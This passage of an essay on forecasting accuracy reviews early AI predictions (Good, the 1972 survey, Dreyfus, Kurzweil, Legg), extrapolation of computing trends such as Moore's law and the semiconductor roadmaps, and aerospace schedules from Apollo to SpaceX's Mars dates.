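I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, predicted something closer to superintelligence. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, and he expected it to set off an "explosion" by designing still better machines. His dates shifted:

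| Year of statement | What Good predicted | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, if it happens within a century | 1972–1989 |
| 1962 | A machine able to take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, in the twentieth century | By 2000 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years | 1984–2004 |

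Good expressed uncertainty better than most of his contemporaries. He gave ranges, attached a condition to his first estimate, and in 1962 put a range on the cost, from about $50 million to $5 billion. But the ranges were too narrow, and over eleven years his central date slipped by about fifteen years. The 1962 date depended on a guess that the hard part was matching the intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine as intelligent as a baby would cost many times more than the lizard machine, and one as intelligent as the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. He offered no measurements to support these ratios.

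### The 1972 survey

Simon, Minsky and Good were prominent, but three people are too few to represent the field. The earliest known survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that his paper gives few details about the method and leaves unclear whether he ran the survey himself.

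Respondents estimated how long it would take to build computers with intelligence at the adult human level. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, reports that nobody chose five years, one person chose ten, 16 chose twenty, 20 chose fifty and 26 chose more than fifty. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give very similar figures as percentages, but these add up to only 62, so they are probably counts too.

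Human-level AI did not exist in 1992 or in 2022, so only the most common answer can still be right. The respondents also took the goal seriously. Of those who answered a question about the risk of intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half called it negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that by then, researchers had been able to watch the field's slow progress for a decade and a half. We therefore can't infer from the survey what the same people would have said in 1960. But it suggests that experts who volunteer predictions in print are more optimistic than colleagues who give a date only when asked.

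### Dreyfus and other sceptics

The best-known early critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote the report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation in 1965. *AI prediction case study 2*, an online version of part of the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, reviews his claims. Dreyfus saw a repeating cycle of early success, lofty claims, unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He expected the optimism of 1965 to fade in the same way, and thought decent chess programs were still a long way off. He also argued that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and that people rely heavily on context and recognise objects through unconscious processes unlike anything in the programs of the time. Muehlhauser expected to find the report unconvincing, but after reading it he judged these criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

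Dreyfus was wrong to treat these difficulties as limits. He wrote that the boundary of what computers could do might be near, that nobody could do anything directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run researchers should think about non-digital ones. Digital computers have since beaten the world chess champion, learned to translate and passed the Turing test. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus, arguing that by "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. On that reading, the later success of systems that learn from examples counts partly in his favour. Armstrong and colleagues think the 1965 text strongly suggests a general limit, and they disregard Dreyfus's later denials.

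In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program written by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. AI researchers enjoyed this because he had been dismissive of chess programs two years earlier. The loss counted against his view of the near future, but he was only an amateur, and programs took another thirty years to beat the world champion.

A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2* compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock. Someone who always predicts failure will be right whenever failure is common, so one success doesn't prove skill. This is a good reason not to treat Dreyfus as a reliable forecaster, but his arguments about language and context were specific enough that they could have been proved wrong, and they held up.

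Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, has a stronger record than Dreyfus. He was also an insider, having helped to organise the 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which components work in groups and no single part has an easily described job. In 1963 he predicted remarkable advances in the field's main approach within ten or twenty years. He expected nothing spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells over the same period, barring a breakthrough, but called that work important in the long run. Today's language models are networks of roughly this kind. Shannon was also right that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", but he gave no date that could be checked.

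### Ninety-five dated predictions

Armstrong and Sotala tried to assess expert judgement with a larger sample, the 95 dated predictions in the Wang and Potter database. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year for human-level AI, usually the stated date or the midpoint of a range. The years varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even without the dates beyond 2100.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular theories about how people choose dates for AI. The first is that predictors expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the author's expected death. The second is that predictors always place AI about twenty years away, close enough to make current work matter but too far off for a failed prediction to embarrass them in their current career.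 The data fit this theory better, with 34 of the 95 predictions having lead times of 16 to 25 years. These include Simon's twenty-year prediction and Good's estimates from 1959, 1962 and 1970. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

The paper's most striking conclusion, that experts' predictions could not be told apart from those of non-experts, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person reached a date, with "expert authority" as one of eight options. As a result, Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert, and five people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the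 error because he and Armstrong had published their data.

Armstrong then redid the analysis with the predictors sorted by type. The AGI researchers in this table are those working directly towards general AI.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
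| All | 36% | 22% |

He still saw a preference for predictions of 10 to 25 years in every group except "everyone else", but warned that the data were very sparse. The preference was much weaker among ordinary AI researchers than among people who chose to work on AGI or write about the future. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose such work, so some of the clustering may come from who was in the sample.

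Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 forecasts in a collection from the same database came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit set of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The people who compiled the data had ties to the same circles. Forecasts by people who read and talk to each other aren't independent evidence, and five forecasts are far too few to show a habit among the founders. Some AI researchers may well favor dates about twenty years away, but this sample can't show how common that is.

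### What went wrong, and for how many

The founders of AI made their errors despite being experienced researchers. Armstrong and colleagues examined the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth meeting. The four researchers who wrote it thought that ten men could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. They divided the subject sensibly and recognised many of the difficulties. Some of them had designed computers, and they were used to solving hard problems by starting with simple models. Anyone comparing credentials would have trusted them over Dreyfus. But nobody had ever built an intelligent machine, so they could not know from experience how much work would remain after a promising start.

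The founders also had little idea how much computing they would need. Minsky said in 1961 that an IBM 704 with only more memory could possibly be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. By one estimate that Muehlhauser cites, a 2015 smartphone was about 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Turing had also assumed that existing machines were fast enough. Perhaps some undiscovered program could have done a great deal with 1960s hardware, but the methods that eventually worked needed far more computing than any machine of the time could provide.

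It was even harder to predict when researchers would find the missing ideas. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish work that needs only effort and money, which managers can estimate fairly well, from work that needs a new insight, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. They note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. The Riemann hypothesis is at least clearly stated, whereas nobody could list the insights that AI still needed. The founders knew that some ideas were missing, but they wrote as though talented people would surely find them within a decade or two.

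Popular accounts exaggerate how many people shared this confidence. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications did not mention how soon human-level AI might arrive. In 1961 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, listened to McCarthy and Minsky argue for optimism and asked, "how long do we have to wait?" J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, wrote in 1960 that people and computers might work as partners for fifteen years before machines could do much thinking alone, but added that this period could be "10 or 500" years.

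Some of the field's leaders were optimistic, even setting aside the *Life* quotation. Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 2006 McCarthy admitted that AI had proved harder than the founders thought. Most researchers had become more cautious by the early 1970s. The median answer in the 1972 survey was fifty years, more than twice as long as Simon had predicted in 1960.

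## Extrapolated trends in computing

The founders of AI mostly relied on judgement to predict dates. A forecaster with a long enough series of measurements can extend it instead, as Russell and Norvig did with chess ratings. Computing has unusually good series of this kind, which probably helps explain why forecasts about it did better than others in the large samples.

### From a trend to a date

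The forecaster first picks something measurable, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and plots its past values. If the quantity has grown by about the same percentage every year, its logarithm rises in a roughly straight line, which is easy to extend. To get a date for an event, the forecaster also needs a threshold, meaning a value at which the event is supposed to happen. A quantity that now stands at x and doubles every D years will reach a threshold X after

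D × log₂(X / x) years.

An extrapolation can fail because growth speeds up or slows down, or because reaching the threshold doesn't bring about the event. The second problem was unlikely to affect Russell and Norvig's prediction, since a program rated higher than the world champion should usually beat him.

In April 1965, Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, made the best-known extrapolation in technology. The number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component had roughly doubled every year since 1959, reaching about 60. Moore expected the doubling to continue for another ten years, which would give about 65,000 components in 1975 (64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536). He was extrapolating ten years ahead from only a handful of data points spanning six years. In 1975 the largest chips came within about a factor of two of his figure, which at that rate of growth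 is an error of one year.

Moore revised the forecast in 1975. He attributed the past growth to larger chips, smaller components, and cleverer layouts that wasted less space. Little wasted space remained, so he expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Doubling every year would have given 67 million components by 1985. Memory chips sold around then had about two million, which matches doubling every two years from 1975. Even the revised forecast was slightly too high, because Moore expected the faster rate to continue for a few more years.

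People now use "Moore's law" for several claims. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses it to mean a doubling every two years, while the chip industry's own plan, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (ITRS, 2001), gives 18 months. Over 15 years, the first version predicts growth by a factor of about 180 and the second by a factor of about 1,000, so anyone grading the prediction has to specify which version they are testing.

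### How the semiconductor roadmaps worked

The US Semiconductor Industry Association organised the first national roadmap in 1992. Industry groups from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The last edition appeared in 2016. IEEE, an engineers' association, has since run a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems.

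More than 800 experts from chip makers, suppliers, universities and research institutes worked on the 2001 edition, in twelve groups on subjects such as lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The groups filled in tables that covered the next 15 years, with a row for each quantity and a column for each year up to 2007 and every third year from 2010. A technology counted as in production once two companies were each making 10,000 parts a month, so readers could later check the predicted dates.

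The experts coloured each cell to show how confident they were. White cells held values with a known solution that manufacturers were already refining, and yellow cells held values with a known solution that still needed development. Red cells held values that nobody knew how to reach in a factory. The industry used the term "red brick wall" for the point where the red cells began. The 1999 edition warned that this wall could block progress by 2005, and two years later the experts thought the industry might reach it as early as 2003.

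The ITRS experts expected the industry to reach some red values late and others never, perhaps because a workaround would make them irrelevant. The colour didn't distinguish the two cases. They also warned readers not to treat every number in the tables as certain, whatever its colour.

The headline rows were closer to targets than to neutral forecasts. A coordinating committee based them partly on the aim of cutting the cost per transistor by 29% a year, as the industry had in the past. It also wanted to counter the working groups' tendency to be conservative.

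The tables were useful mainly because they gave chip makers and their many suppliers a common date to plan for. A new generation of chips may need new lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, masks and test equipment from different companies at about the same time. A supplier has no customers if it is ready two years early, and can delay everyone else if it is two years late.

### The tables and the outcomes

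The last year in the 2001 tables was 2016. Here are some of their values for that year, with approximate figures for what manufacturers had achieved by then.

| Quantity | 2001 edition's value for 2016 | Outcome by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre, high-performance processors | 28.5 million | 16 million (Intel server chip), 25 million (Nvidia graphics chip) |
| Length of a transistor's gate | 9 nanometres | 20 nanometres |
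| Capacity of a memory (DRAM) chip | 64 gigabits | Usually 8 gigabits |
| Diameter of silicon wafers | 450 mm | 300 mm |

Transistor density largely kept pace with the forecast. The graphics chip came within about 12% of the value in the table, and the server chip was roughly two and a half years behind at the growth rate the experts assumed. This is very good for a 15-year forecast. Yet the industry reached these densities without some of the steps in the same tables. Gates remained more than twice as long as planned, and chip makers gave up on the larger wafers. They packed transistors together in other ways, including new transistor shapes. Memory chips did much worse, falling three doublings short of the forecast.

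The worst failure was in forecasting clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition* (2005) raised the projected values for later years, even though progress had already stalled. The last row of this table gives the approximate top speeds of Intel's desktop processors, including speeds reached only in short bursts.

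| Clock frequency (GHz) | 2001 | 2005 | 2010 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 edition | 1.7 | 5.2 | 11.5 | 28.8 | – |
| 2005 edition | – | 5.2 | 15.1 | 39.7 | 73.1 |
| Intel's fastest desktop processors | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

The 2005 edition was already wrong about chip frequency in 2005. Intel had cancelled a 4 GHz processor in October 2004. The experts calculated the frequency from the time a transistor takes to switch, which they expected to keep shrinking by nearly 15% a year. Their figure was therefore the speed a chip could reach if transistors were the only constraint, but by 2005 the main constraint was heat.

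A chip's switching power is roughly proportional to C × V² × f, where C is the electrical capacitance it charges in each cycle, V is the voltage and f is the frequency. The ITRS tables projected that between 2005 and 2020, f would rise 14-fold and V would fall from 1.1 to 0.7 volts, so V² × f would grow by a factor of 5.7. But the power limit for a high-performance chip would rise only from 167 to 198 watts, a factor of 1.2. For these figures to be consistent, C would have to fall by almost 80%, even though the number of transistors was supposed to double every three years. Readers could have noticed this problem in 2005 by doing the same calculation. The 2007 edition cut the projected growth in frequency from about 17% a year to about 8%, which was still too high. Chip makers instead used their extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

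A third kind of outcome is a roadmap step that arrives very late, as extreme ultraviolet lithography did. It prints finer patterns than older machines by using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres instead of 193. In the early 2000s its developers expected to have it in factories before the end of the decade. ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition* (2013) still describes it as delayed, for lack of sufficiently powerful light sources, fast coatings and flawless masks. Samsung and TSMC began volume production with it in 2018 and 2019. In the meantime, chip makers kept using 193-nanometre light and printed a single layer in two or more passes, which nearly doubled the cost of lithography but kept density on schedule.

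The 2001 roadmap was a success if judged by transistor density, even though much of its list of steps failed. The industry could tolerate failed steps because it had substitutes for them, but where it had none, as with clock frequency, the trend ended.

### Did the roadmap predict progress or cause it?

The 2001 edition's foreword presents the roadmap as a prediction of the industry's main trends. By 2013, the ITRS committee described it more as a guide to where research should focus than as a forecast. The committee also accepted "to a certain extent" that the roadmap had been a self-fulfilling prophecy, since companies had measured themselves against it and it had stimulated research. If so, accurate values in its tables are partly evidence of good coordination and weaker evidence of foresight.

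The trend was over thirty years old in 1992, so the roadmap cannot have started it. Companies also did not simply follow the schedule. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s they introduced a new generation of chips about every three years, and in the late 1990s about every two. In 2001 the experts expected a return to three years, but leading companies kept introducing a new generation about every two years for another decade. A published date can push competitors to beat it, so the roadmap may have helped make its own forecast too slow.

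The failures limit how much progress can be credited to coordination. Suppliers had a shared date for extreme ultraviolet light and missed it by about a decade, and agreement could not solve the problem of heat in a 15 GHz processor. Steady improvement is also common in industries that had nothing like the ITRS. Farmer and Lafond found it in solar panels, plastics and many industrial chemicals, although costs there usually fell by 5–10% a year and transistor costs fell far faster. Most plausibly, the roadmap made an existing trend faster or more regular in areas where engineers could find solutions. The size of that effect can't be measured because we can't observe how the industry would have developed without the roadmap.

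### How quickly a trend forecast loses accuracy

A trend line usually comes without a statement of how wrong it may be. Farmer and Lafond derived one. They assume that a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, which means that each year

log cost (this year) = log cost (last year) + μ + random shock.

The drift μ is the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, and is negative if the cost is falling. The shocks average zero and have standard deviation K. Their effects are permanent, so the forecaster starts from the latest cost and does not expect it to return to its earlier trend line.

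Suppose the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and looks t years ahead. The forecast is the present log cost plus t times the estimated μ. There are two reasons for it to miss. Each of the next t years brings a new shock with variance K², and because the shocks are independent their variances add up to K²t. The estimate of μ is also imperfect, with variance K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies it by t, which multiplies the variance by t². Altogether,

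error variance = K² × (t + t²/m).

When K is also estimated from the same data, one multiplies the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which makes little difference unless m is small. In the bracket, the term for future shocks is larger until t = m, after which the term for uncertainty about the trend is larger. Moore's 1965 forecast was past that point, with six years of history and a lead time of ten years.

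Take the price of a transistor. The data cover 38 years, so m = 37, with μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24. For a lead time of ten years:

- The log cost should fall by 10 × 0.50 = 5, which means that the cost falls to 1/148 of its present value (e⁵ ≈ 148).
- The bracket is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7, and the correction of 36/34 raises it to about 13.5.
- Multiplying by K² = 0.0576 gives a variance of 0.77, or a standard deviation of 0.88.

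Since e^0.88 ≈ 2.4, the cost would typically be within a factor of 2.4 of the forecast, or between about 1/60 and 1/360 of its present value.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means making forecasts for past years using only the data available at the time. With m = 5, they made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with lead time as predicted but were about twice as large as the formula implied. This is probably because shocks are not independent, and a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Correcting for this raises the typical error in the transistor example from a factor of 2.4 to a factor of 3.3.

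At the transistor's rate of improvement, an error of a factor of 3.3 corresponds to only about 2.4 years. For solar panels, with μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and 34 years of data, the same calculation gives a smaller typical error in the price after ten years, a factor of 2.1, but a larger one of about seven and a half years in the date at which panels reach a given price. Rapid improvement makes quantities harder to predict and dates easier, as with Kurzweil's forecast of supercomputer speed.

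The tests were somewhat biased in favor of extrapolation. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including crude oil and nuclear power, because the full data showed no statistically significant fall in cost. Past forecasters, without the full data, could not have known which technologies to drop. For lead times of more than 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied, though few of the series were long enough to test this well. However, the remaining 53 technologies include several whose trends broke, so the measured errors already reflect those breaks.

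### Time or production?

The random walk treats progress as something that comes with the passing of time. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright had proposed that the cost of aircraft depends on how many a manufacturer has already built, because people learn by doing. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies. These are the main ones:

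| Law | What determines cost |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time: cost falls by a constant percentage a year |
| Wright | Total production to date |
| Goddard | Production in the current year (economies of scale) |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and current production |
| Nordhaus | Time and total production |

The sixth formula was Wright's law with a one-year delay. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Goddard's law did worst at short lead times, while Moore's law and the Sinclair law did relatively worse at long ones. The Nordhaus law fitted past data well but predicted so poorly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. A formula with more variables can fit chance patterns in past data that don't recur.

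Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting laws. The costs of beer and aluminium were among the easiest to predict. Information technology improved unusually fast, but other technologies also followed exponentials.

Moore's and Wright's laws performed similarly because production also tended to grow exponentially. If total production grows as e^(gt) and cost falls as e^(−at), then cost is proportional to production raised to the power −a/g, which is Wright's law. The data therefore can't show whether time or production causes the fall in cost. If production stopped growing, Moore's law predicts that progress would continue at the same rate, while Wright's law predicts that it would slow down, because each further doubling of total production would take longer. Anyone extending a trend that has depended on rapidly rising output or spending needs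 a reason to think that the rise will continue.

### From hardware to intelligence

None of these trends measures intelligence. To predict AI from them, forecasters have to say how much computing power is enough, and they have usually said as much as a human brain has.

Moravec made the best-known early estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. Engineers can imitate some of the retina's work, such as detecting edges and motion, so he worked out how much computing this would take and scaled it up to the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he estimated about 10 trillion operations a second, and expected supercomputers to reach this by 2010 and $1,000 computers by 2030. A decade later he raised the estimate to 100 trillion and expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s.

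If anything, his predicted dates for the hardware were too late. Supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations a second in the early 2000s, and graphics cards costing less than $1,000 did so in 2017. But human-level AI did not exist in the early 2000s, and nobody knew how to achieve it with a 2017 graphics card.

Moravec estimated the computing needed to run a mind, but today's AI systems also have to learn. Outside estimates put the computing used to train GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take a machine performing 10 trillion operations a second more than 60,000 years. Moravec argued that software would improve as researchers got faster machines. That is roughly what happened, but it makes the brain comparison a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive.

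If hardware doubles in power every 18 months, an estimate of the brain's computing power that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 moves the predicted date for matching it by only ten doublings, or 15 years. Forecasters could therefore disagree enormously about the brain and still agree that its equivalent would arrive in the first half of the twenty-first century. The calculation omits the time needed to find the right software, so their agreement was less reassuring than it looked.

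Kurzweil expected computing power to grow faster than Moravec did. In his 1999 book, he estimated that the brain performs 20 quadrillion calculations a second, 2,000 times Moravec's first figure. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by 2019 and a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029. Graphics cards at about that price in 2019 managed 13 trillion operations a second at ordinary precision, or around 100 trillion at low precision, so his forecast for 2019 was too high by a factor of roughly 200 to 1,500.

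His list for 2009 had been more accurate on hardware. He expected a $1,000 personal computer to perform about a trillion calculations a second, and a PC with a good graphics card could do that by 2008. He also predicted that cars would drive themselves on long journeys along intelligent roads, which did not exist in 2009. The volunteers who graded the whole list found 42% of it at least weakly true. The list mixes hardware trends with guesses about how people would use the hardware, so that figure is a poor measure of how well trend extrapolation works.

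Kurzweil's date of 2029 for a machine passing the Turing test has proved much more accurate than his forecast of what $1,000 would buy. Many critics had thought the date far too early, but GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025. This success would only partly support his reasoning, however, because companies reached this level by training systems in data centres with many thousands of chips, long before a $1,000 computer could perform 20 quadrillion calculations a second. He correctly expected growing computing power to matter more than most people thought, but the calculation behind the date has already failed.

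Forecasters can avoid the brain comparison by extrapolating the performance of AI systems, as recent work on task time horizons does. Long before such data existed, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, estimated at the end of 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He has said his view came from reading Kurzweil's book around 2001 and becoming convinced that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades.

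Legg made his forecast about 17 years ahead, which fits the old pattern of placing AI about twenty years away. But he did not move the date as it came closer, whereas Good postponed his by fifteen years over an eleven-year period. Legg stood by 2028 in 2024, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder*, and was still "comfortable" with it in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

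Grading Legg's forecast depends on what he means by "minimal" AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he means a system that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would also cover exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories, and he expects it three to six years later. The minimal standard seems no easier to meet than his earlier definition of AGI. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he had already told Patel that AGI meant a machine that could do the cognitive things people can typically do. A machine would pass his test if people who tried hard could no longer find such a task on which it fell below human performance. In September 2026 he thought it was too early to say that anyone had built such a machine.

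Legg's forecast is more useful than most from its time because it includes a probability, a date and a rough test, but one forecast can't show whether he is well calibrated. If minimal AGI arrives when he predicted, he will deserve far more credit than the many researchers who in 2011 expected it in 50 to 100 years or never.

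## Engineering schedules in aerospace

Engineers usually estimate a completion date by planning the work rather than by extending a trend. They list the parts of a system that doesn't exist yet, estimate how long each will take to design, build and test, and add up the times along the longest chain of dependent tasks. Aerospace schedules are well documented because governments paid for much of the work and published the dates. Aerospace is also a favourable case for planners, since physicists understood the mechanics of spaceflight long before anyone attempted it.

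### Apollo

On 25 May 1961, President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The only American human spaceflight by then had lasted fifteen minutes. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969 and its crew returned four days later, five months before the deadline.

Kennedy's end point left graders almost nothing to argue about, unlike AGI. The planners also had equations that connected the work to the goal. A rocket that burns propellant gains a speed of

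Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁),

where vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass before the burn and m₁ the mass after it. Leaving Earth orbit for the Moon takes about 3.1 km/s, and a good hydrogen engine of the 1960s had an exhaust speed of about 4.1 km/s. The mass ratio is therefore e^(3.1/4.1) ≈ 2.1, so a little over half of the mass in orbit has to be propellant. Engineers could do this for every stage of the journey and work out how large a rocket they needed before anyone had built it.

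Apollo's engineers could not calculate everything. NASA didn't choose how to get to the Moon until July 1962. Its contractor fixed violent instabilities in the main engine largely by trial and error. It set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the combustion would settle down.

The programme tested each part of the journey before relying on it. Ten crewed Gemini flights in 1965 and 1966 showed that astronauts could dock two spacecraft, work outside them and survive two weeks in orbit. Apollo 7 tested the capsule in Earth orbit, Apollo 8 took it around the Moon, Apollo 9 tested the lander in Earth orbit, and Apollo 10 flew the lander to within about 15 km of the lunar surface. These four flights and the landing took nine months.

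Apollo also had money and some slack in its schedule. NASA's share of federal spending rose from about 1% in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966. Its engineers had reportedly estimated the cost at $10–12 billion, but its head, James Webb, told the White House about $20 billion. The final cost was about $25 billion. An early draft of Kennedy's speech set 1967 as the date for the landing, and NASA asked for a looser one. The programme needed the extra time, because a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in January 1967 and delayed the first crewed flight by twenty months. The landing took place in 1969, two years after the date in the draft.

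The Soviet Union had the same equations but lost the race to the Moon. It committed to a landing only in 1964, had less money, and never test-fired the complete first stage of its N1 rocket on the ground. All four N1 launches between 1969 and 1972 failed.

### Two plans for Mars

Two months after the first Moon landing, the Space Task Group, a committee led by Vice-President Spiro Agnew, gave President Nixon *The Post-Apollo Space Program* (1969), a plan for what should follow. According to NASA's history, the long-term goal was a human mission to Mars before the end of the century. Thomas Paine, then head of NASA, thought it could happen in the early 1980s, according to *Humans to Mars*, a history of fifty years of mission planning.

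Some of the technology was well advanced. NASA was testing its NERVA nuclear rocket engine in Nevada, and *The Space Shuttle Decision* gives the planned flight version an exhaust speed of 26,500 feet per second (8.1 km/s), nearly twice that of the best hydrogen-oxygen rocket. In the equation above, this cuts the share of propellant for a 3.1 km/s burn from over half to about a third. The engine would have been ready for missions soon after 1975, but NASA had no approved mission for it.

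Nixon adopted none of the Mars options. By 1975 NASA's share of federal spending had fallen to about 1%, and the government had stopped work on NERVA. Funding fell because demand had fallen. Voters and Congress had paid to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and nobody was racing them to Mars. Even with funding, the technology might not have been ready, since a crew would have had to spend about two years in space and nobody had yet spent three weeks there.

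President George H. W. Bush announced the Space Exploration Initiative in July 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of Apollo 11. It called for a return to the Moon and then a journey to Mars. He later set a goal of reaching Mars before 2019. The press reported a cost of about $500 billion over two or three decades. Congress refused nearly all the early funding, and the initiative ended within four years. Engineers had again done too little of the work to show whether the dates were realistic.

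### The Space Shuttle and the X-30

Nixon approved the Space Shuttle in January 1972. NASA had justified it with forecasts of how often it would fly and what each flight would cost.

| | Forecast in the early 1970s | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First orbital flight | March 1978 | April 1981 |
| Flights to the end of 1990 | 514 | 38 |
| Flights per year | About 43 | 4.5 on average (135 in 30 years), 9 at most |
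| Cost per flight, in 2010 dollars | Under $60 million | $450 million to $1.5 billion |

The lower cost in the last row is NASA's figure for a mission, and the higher one is the cost of the whole programme divided by the number of flights. The forecast excluded development costs, so it is fairer to compare it with the lower figure, which is still about eight times as high.

The three-year delay was the smallest of these errors, and technology, money and demand all contributed to the others. Technicians had to inspect tens of thousands of heat-resistant tiles and overhaul the engines, so the shortest gap between flights of the same orbiter was 54 days instead of the planned two weeks. The budget office had allowed only about half of what a fully reusable craft would have cost to develop, so NASA built one that was cheaper to develop but more expensive to operate. Satellite owners never had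 close to 43 payloads a year to launch. Low demand raised the cost of each flight, because NASA had to pay its ground staff however rarely the Shuttle flew.

The X-30 is a clearer case of technical failure. In 1986 President Reagan promised a plane that by the end of the 1990s would take off from a runway and either reach orbit or fly to Tokyo in two hours. It depended on the scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it faster than sound. The equations for this flow were over a century old, but nobody could solve them reliably at 15 or 20 times the speed of sound, and wind tunnels could not sustain realistic conditions above about eight times the speed of sound. As designers learned more, their estimates of the plane's weight grew several-fold. The government gave up on the plane in the early 1990s after spending well over a billion dollars. In 2004 a small unmanned scramjet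 flew at nearly ten times the speed of sound for about ten seconds, after a rocket accelerated it.

The physics was "known" in different senses for Apollo and the X-30. Apollo's planners could calculate the answer or test it on the ground, while the X-30's designers knew only which equations the answer would satisfy.

### SpaceX and its Mars dates

Elon Musk's company SpaceX has missed every target date for Mars that has passed, but it has done what the Space Shuttle was supposed to do. TRT World's *Mission impossible* (2025) lists most of the dates in the following table.

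| Year of statement | Stated date | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Reaching Mars within a decade (a hope) | Missed |
| 2016 | Cargo in 2022, crew in 2024 | Both missed |
| 2022 | First people in 2029 at the earliest | Not yet due |
| 2025 | Uncrewed flight by the end of 2026, with a "50-50 chance" | Abandoned in February 2026 |

In a 2017 talk, Musk repeated the dates of 2022 and 2024 and called the first "aspirational", so they were targets. Only the 2025 statement was a forecast with a probability, and because he put it at 50%, a miss counts little against him. In February 2026 SpaceX gave up that year's launch opportunity to concentrate on the Moon. Earth and Mars line up suitably only every 26 months, so the next chance comes in late 2028 or early 2029 (Pombo, 2026, *SpaceX posterga el viaje al Planeta Rojo para priorizar la Luna*). Missing a launch opportunity by a month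 therefore delays a flight by more than two years. The first cargo flight, which in 2016 was planned for 2022, will come at least six years late.

All these plans depend on Starship, a very large rocket that SpaceX intends to make fully reusable. In September 2026, Wall reported in *SpaceX pushes next Starship launch back to Sept. 28* (2026) that SpaceX was preparing Starship's first orbital flight, which would carry 26 communications satellites. Jones reported in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026) that the rocket had reached orbit by mid-October but still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly full missions to the Moon or Mars.

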